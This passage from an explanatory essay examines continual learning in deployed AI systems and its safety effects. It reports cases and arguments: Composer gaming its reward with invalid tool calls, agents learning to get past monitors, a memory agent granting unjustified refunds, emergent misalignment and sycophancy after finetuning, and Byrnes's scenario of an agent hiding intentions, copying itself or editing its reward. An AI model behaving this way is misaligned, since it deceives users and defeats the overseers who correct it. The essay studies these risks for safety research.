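Here θ stands for the network's weights and Φ for its output. The adjusted inputs come to resemble the old data, and the network trains on them together with the new data, so replay needs no stored buffer. The privacy problem remains, though, because the technique comes from research on attacks that extract training data from networks.

In tests on standard image collections, Janetzky and colleagues combined ReCL with six existing methods, including elastic weight consolidation and ordinary replay, and found that adding ReCL reduced forgetting further. The 2026 version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, adds data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch and a test on streaming machine data, and again reports large gains.

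The streaming test is closer to live use, but predicting from a stream of data is different from deciding when to service a machine. Feuerriegel's study used past records, which can't show how a machine would have run if someone had serviced it earlier. A live model would also affect its own training data. If it correctly predicts a breakdown and a technician prevents it, the breakdown doesn't appear in the data, and the model could learn that its warning was a false alarm.

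### Products that learn from their users

The ride-hailing company Lyft had to deal with this kind of feedback loop because assigning a driver to a passenger moves the driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system that kept updating its value estimates from the outcomes of its matches. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system allowed drivers to complete millions more rides and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue each year.

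Before the global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between policies in live use to measure the effect of each. This is a much stronger test than comparing revenue before and after. Lyft's researchers credit the gains to online learning. Comparing the system with a frozen copy would test that claim directly, but Behdin and colleagues don't mention doing this.

Cursor's Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, learns when to make a suggestion and when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

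0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

So making a suggestion raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely after a high reward and less likely after a low one. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions often.

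The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefited mainly from having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

Tab is a borderline case of continual learning by Behdin and colleagues' own standard, although they present it as a success. Cursor's training process, rather than the model, determines when the model changes, so Tab could equally count as very frequent retraining.

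Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text stays in the final code, and a newer model raised that amount by 20 percent.

Cursor's Composer also exploited its reward, by making invalid tool calls and asking too many questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least exposes such behaviour. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when the help gets worse, so each exploit serves as a bug report. But engineers still have to spot the problem, as Cursor's did when Composer began making fewer edits. Feedback will also become less frequent as agents work for hours without supervision, though it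 may be clearer because users will judge the finished work.

Updates can also undo earlier repairs. *ESCROW* (2026) replayed feedback from a business system in four rounds, each with 210 cases from a 15-day period. When the agent kept no record of the cases it had already resolved, its success rate on past cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7. Keeping the record only slightly limited what it learned from new cases.

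### From benchmarks to the field

Benchmarks for industrial systems usually simulate change. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), for example, progressively blurs photographs of magnetic tiles to imitate a camera going out of focus. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection, acknowledges that its tests don't capture new inspection hardware, changing quality standards or long-term changes in how people label defects. Real production lines can have all of these at once. Deployment also reveals problems that a benchmark's designers might never think to include, such as Composer's invalid calls.

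Such evidence is still scarce. *On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026), which tested machine-listening software on two small devices, notes that few studies of acoustic monitoring involve physical deployment. The published evidence is probably also skewed toward success, because companies choose what to publish. Cursor described two failures that it had already fixed, but a company that abandoned a learning system has little reason to write about it.

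Most tests are also short. *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2024) criticises tuning an agent's settings over the whole length of an experiment, because the result can't show whether the agent would keep learning in a longer run. Domberg and Schildbach's car spent about 40 minutes learning on the real track. At 20 steps per second, it would have needed almost 42 hours to reach the 3 million steps after which the performance of Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant collapsed.

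## Whether learning in use changes an agent's goals and outdates its safety tests

Cursor's engineers can test each new version of Composer because they release updates one at a time. An agent that updated itself during every conversation would leave no time for testing between updates. It could pass all its safety tests before release and behave quite differently a few months later, without anyone deciding to change it.

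### Why a test before release can expire

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual process, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. Users get the same model that the evaluators tested, so the results hold until the next version. If the weights keep changing after deployment, the results apply only to the model as it was when tested.

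Barez imagines how a coding assistant called CodeBot could become less safe without any attacker. Its weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Some users who object to a refusal are security professionals with a good reason, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually pleases people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. It also picks up knowledge of software exploits from legitimate discussions. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there.

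Many alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as its developers intend) also assume a single, unchanging base model, as Stephanie Chan points out in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* Her example is post-training with reinforcement learning from feedback, which developers commonly use to make chatbots helpful and harmless. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, gives two more examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data protects less if the agent can learn the same material in use. A second model that monitors the agent becomes less useful if the agent learns from the monitor's verdicts, because this trains the agent to get past the monitor.

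Continued learning also complicates regulation and liability. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules based on the computing power used to train a model, which is a poor measure of what it learns later. Liability becomes harder to assign because a user may help cause harm without being able to notice it. For example, an insurance agent's everyday use might gradually make a model discriminate against clients without that person having any way to tell.

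### Testing a whole trajectory

Testing every copy after every update isn't feasible when each user's copy learns separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a sample of the paths that learning can take. They describe an agent by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), and call the way these change with experience its trajectory.

Evaluators would run many copies of an agent through long simulated use, some with ordinary users and others with attackers. At regular intervals they would pause the learning, give each copy the same tests, then resume the learning. The pause would keep the copies from learning to pass the tests, though they could still behave differently if they recognised the simulation.

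Evaluators would detect weakening safeguards by tracking how often each copy complies with harmful requests. They would also check whether a change in one tendency had affected another. If users reward an agent for quick answers, for example, evaluators should check whether it has become less honest about its mistakes, even though nobody was training its honesty. Other tests would show whether old skills had faded or unexpected ones had appeared.

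An overall rate can hide changes in individual outcomes. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two consecutive versions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, an updated agent answers 40 that it used to refuse and refuses 40 that it used to answer. Its refusal rate is the same, but 8 percent of outcomes have changed, and evaluators know which 80 requests to inspect. This measure doesn't detect a decline in the quality of answers when the agent answers a request in both versions.

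Pacchiardi and colleagues would also use the recorded trajectories to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. They see two possible obstacles. Small differences between copies may grow too fast to predict. If a difference doubled every session, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten. Learning may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that an agent settles into and rarely leaves, and the simulations may never reach the bad ones. A single example would prove that either problem exists, but good runs can't rule it out, however many there are.

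How an agent treats surprise could affect both problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a novelty-seeking agent may be harder to predict but will reveal more of its possible behaviour in testing. One that minimises surprise may be steadier but more likely to get stuck.

### What happened to agents that updated themselves

The proposal is untested as a whole, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran experiments much like it. In one, a coding agent built up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. In another, an agent rearranged its own working steps to score better on coding problems. The researchers then gave both agents harmful coding requests, and afterwards tried simple repairs:

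| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Working steps | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Working steps | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fix for memory was an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules. The other agent got a safety reminder when it combined several attempts into one answer.

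Counting only refusals would have overstated the damage from memory, because about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The baseline agent had no memory, so part of the effect may come from putting any long coding advice in the context.

Shao and colleagues also followed two kinds of agent over time. When language models trained on coding problems they had written themselves, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer service agent with a memory stayed stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. The researchers found in its logs that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. They used only ten test questions at each check, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but testing every ten rounds let them find the probable cause.

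### Narrow training with broad effects

These experiments measured changes in behaviour, which may or may not reflect changed goals. The LessWrong post describes three ways in which learning in use could change an agent's goals: developers lose control over how lessons generalise, the agent revises its goals by reasoning about them, or goals spread between copies of the agent.

The concern with the most experimental support is that developers lose control over how an agent generalises. Before release, they can choose training data that encourage good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to billing by the hour, which may make people less honest about how they spend their time.

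Finetuning, or further training of an existing model, on a narrow task can change how the model behaves on unrelated ones. After Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

To measure it more carefully, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, finetuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

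shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model was deceptive in 60 percent of its answers before finetuning and 77 percent afterwards, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. These are averages over the datasets for five of the models:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 points |
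| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 points |

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Models finetuned on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shifts. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability. Qwen's resistance may be due to the finetuning method, which left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once.

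The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight general questions and gives one overall score. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on that test, even though their answers had become more discriminatory. Among pairs of finetuned models with identical scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A trajectory test that tracked only a single safety score could therefore miss many changes in behaviour.

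Some side effects may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before finetuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This result is encouraging for Pacchiardi and colleagues' monitors, although a deployed agent would go through many updates on data that nobody chose.

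A similar spread happened in a real product, ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. This shows that a rewarded tendency can spread, but it doesn't show that goals do, because the tendency was a harmless habit of style and arose in the company's own training.

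### Goals revised by reasoning or passed between copies

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. In one form of this, which the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare matters. The LessWrong post suggests that an agent could do the same when its goals conflict, when it meets situations its instructions don't cover, or when its picture of the world changes. An agent with lasting memory could then keep its conclusion.

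The case for this route rests on argument, and other researchers disagree with it, according to the post. One objection is that an agent might reflect only on how to achieve its goals and never question the goals themselves. The reply is that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so the agent is already in the habit of questioning goals. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent would also question its most basic goals.

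Goals could also spread if many copies of an agent shared a memory or learned from each other's outputs. Alex Mallen argues that some goals would spread more than others, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to future copies. The cases observed so far are indirect, such as chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text online that helps other people call up the same persona.

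Mentions of goblins also spread through training data. OpenAI found many creature words in the data for its next model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. A tendency can evidently pass from one model to the next without any model trying to spread it. It is unclear whether a goal could spread the same way.

### What a prediction error can't correct

Surprise helps an agent correct its beliefs about the world, but a prediction error doesn't show which goals are right. A temporal-difference (TD) learner corrects its estimates towards the reward it receives, so if that reward leaves out something that matters, its estimates will leave it out too.

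Suppose a service agent's reward is the customer's rating. An unjustified refund earns 1, a polite refusal earns 0.4, and the conversation then ends. A TD learner that starts with a value of 0.5 for both will raise its estimate for refunds to 1 and lower its estimate for refusals to 0.4. It then grants every refund, and because its prediction errors are zero, nothing surprises it even though the company is losing money. If the company now subtracts 0.8 from the reward for each unjustified refund, the next one produces an error of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the agent soon learns to refuse. The learning rule worked equally well both times, and the agent's behavior improved because a person changed the reward.

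In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update to GPT-4o. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in offline tests and in a trial with users, but the model validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no test used to approve the release measured sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

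### Silver and Sutton's proposal and Byrnes's reply

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that future agents will learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable facts such as exam results or heart rate. They recognise that an agent pursuing a single number wouldn't do what its users want, because the number leaves things out, so they suggest that a neural network choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

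This would let the company in the refund example correct its mistake by complaining. Silver says a system told to make paperclips could change course as soon as it started to distress people, but he adds that much more research is needed to make this safe.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. One of his objections is that an agent can satisfy a measurement without doing what the user wanted. For example, it could raise a user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the people who give that feedback. He thinks adjusting the mix of measurements doesn't help if every available mix rewards something dangerous.

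His other objection is that although TD learning pushes the agent's learned values towards the actual reward, they can differ in situations the agent has never experienced, and an agent that invents new plans will often be in such situations. The next reward normally corrects a wrong value, but the correction comes too late if the plan is to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward. In Byrnes's human example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, so they never experience the reward that would change their minds.

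Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents by watching what they do, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent is good enough at planning to anticipate the correction and hide its intentions. So the disagreement is mostly about whether human feedback will still be timely and reliable when agents are much more capable. Byrnes supports his prediction with reasoning about algorithms and analogies with people, not an experiment on such an agent. He also says that his bleakest conclusion, an agent indifferent to whether people live or die, doesn't apply to current language models, which get much of their behaviour from human writing. But he has identified a real gap in Silver and Sutton's sketch of future agents, which doesn't explain how to protect the feedback from interference by the agent.

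### Reading, reviewing and undoing updates

A common reply to these worries is that people can inspect what an agent has learned. The LessWrong post favours memories written in plain language for this reason, and also suggests that learning in use could let developers correct bad behaviour sooner. Someone can delete a written memory that causes harm but, as Barez points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

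But it can be hard to tell which note is harmful, since even a true one can be, and the service agent's lesson about refunds was probably true. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a note by its effects. The researchers freeze the agent's memory, remove one entry, and compare the agent's performance on later tasks with and without it, repeating each comparison five times. With 100 entries and ten later tasks, this takes 5,000 runs without an entry, plus 50 with the full memory. The test could also miss a harmful lesson recorded in two entries, since removing either would leave the other. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned without access to its weights.

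Undoing an update works well if the developers have kept the earlier version. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An agent that learned continuously would need regular saved copies, and restoring one would also erase anything useful it had learned since, as periodic resets do in test-time adaptation. Restoring a model also doesn't undo what it has already said or done. It is safer to hold each update until a monitor approves the behaviour the update is based on, but this depends on the monitor recognising the problem.

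Retraining is less reliable than restoring an old copy. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the quick repair largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. They tested only one base model. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its safety score rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

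Barez suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from the version evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it goes further. The limit would have to apply to behaviour as well as weights, because even a very small adapter can cause emergent misalignment, as Domingues and colleagues note. Barez also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but the tools to do this don't exist yet.

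Explicit rules are easier to review than weights. A schema learner also keeps its rules about what actions do separate from its goals, so correcting a false rule need not change what the agent is trying to achieve. But a reviewer who checked only whether the rules were accurate would approve "unhappy customer / give refund / high rating". To find the problem, the reviewer would also have to check the goal by asking whether the company wants high ratings regardless of how the agent gets them.
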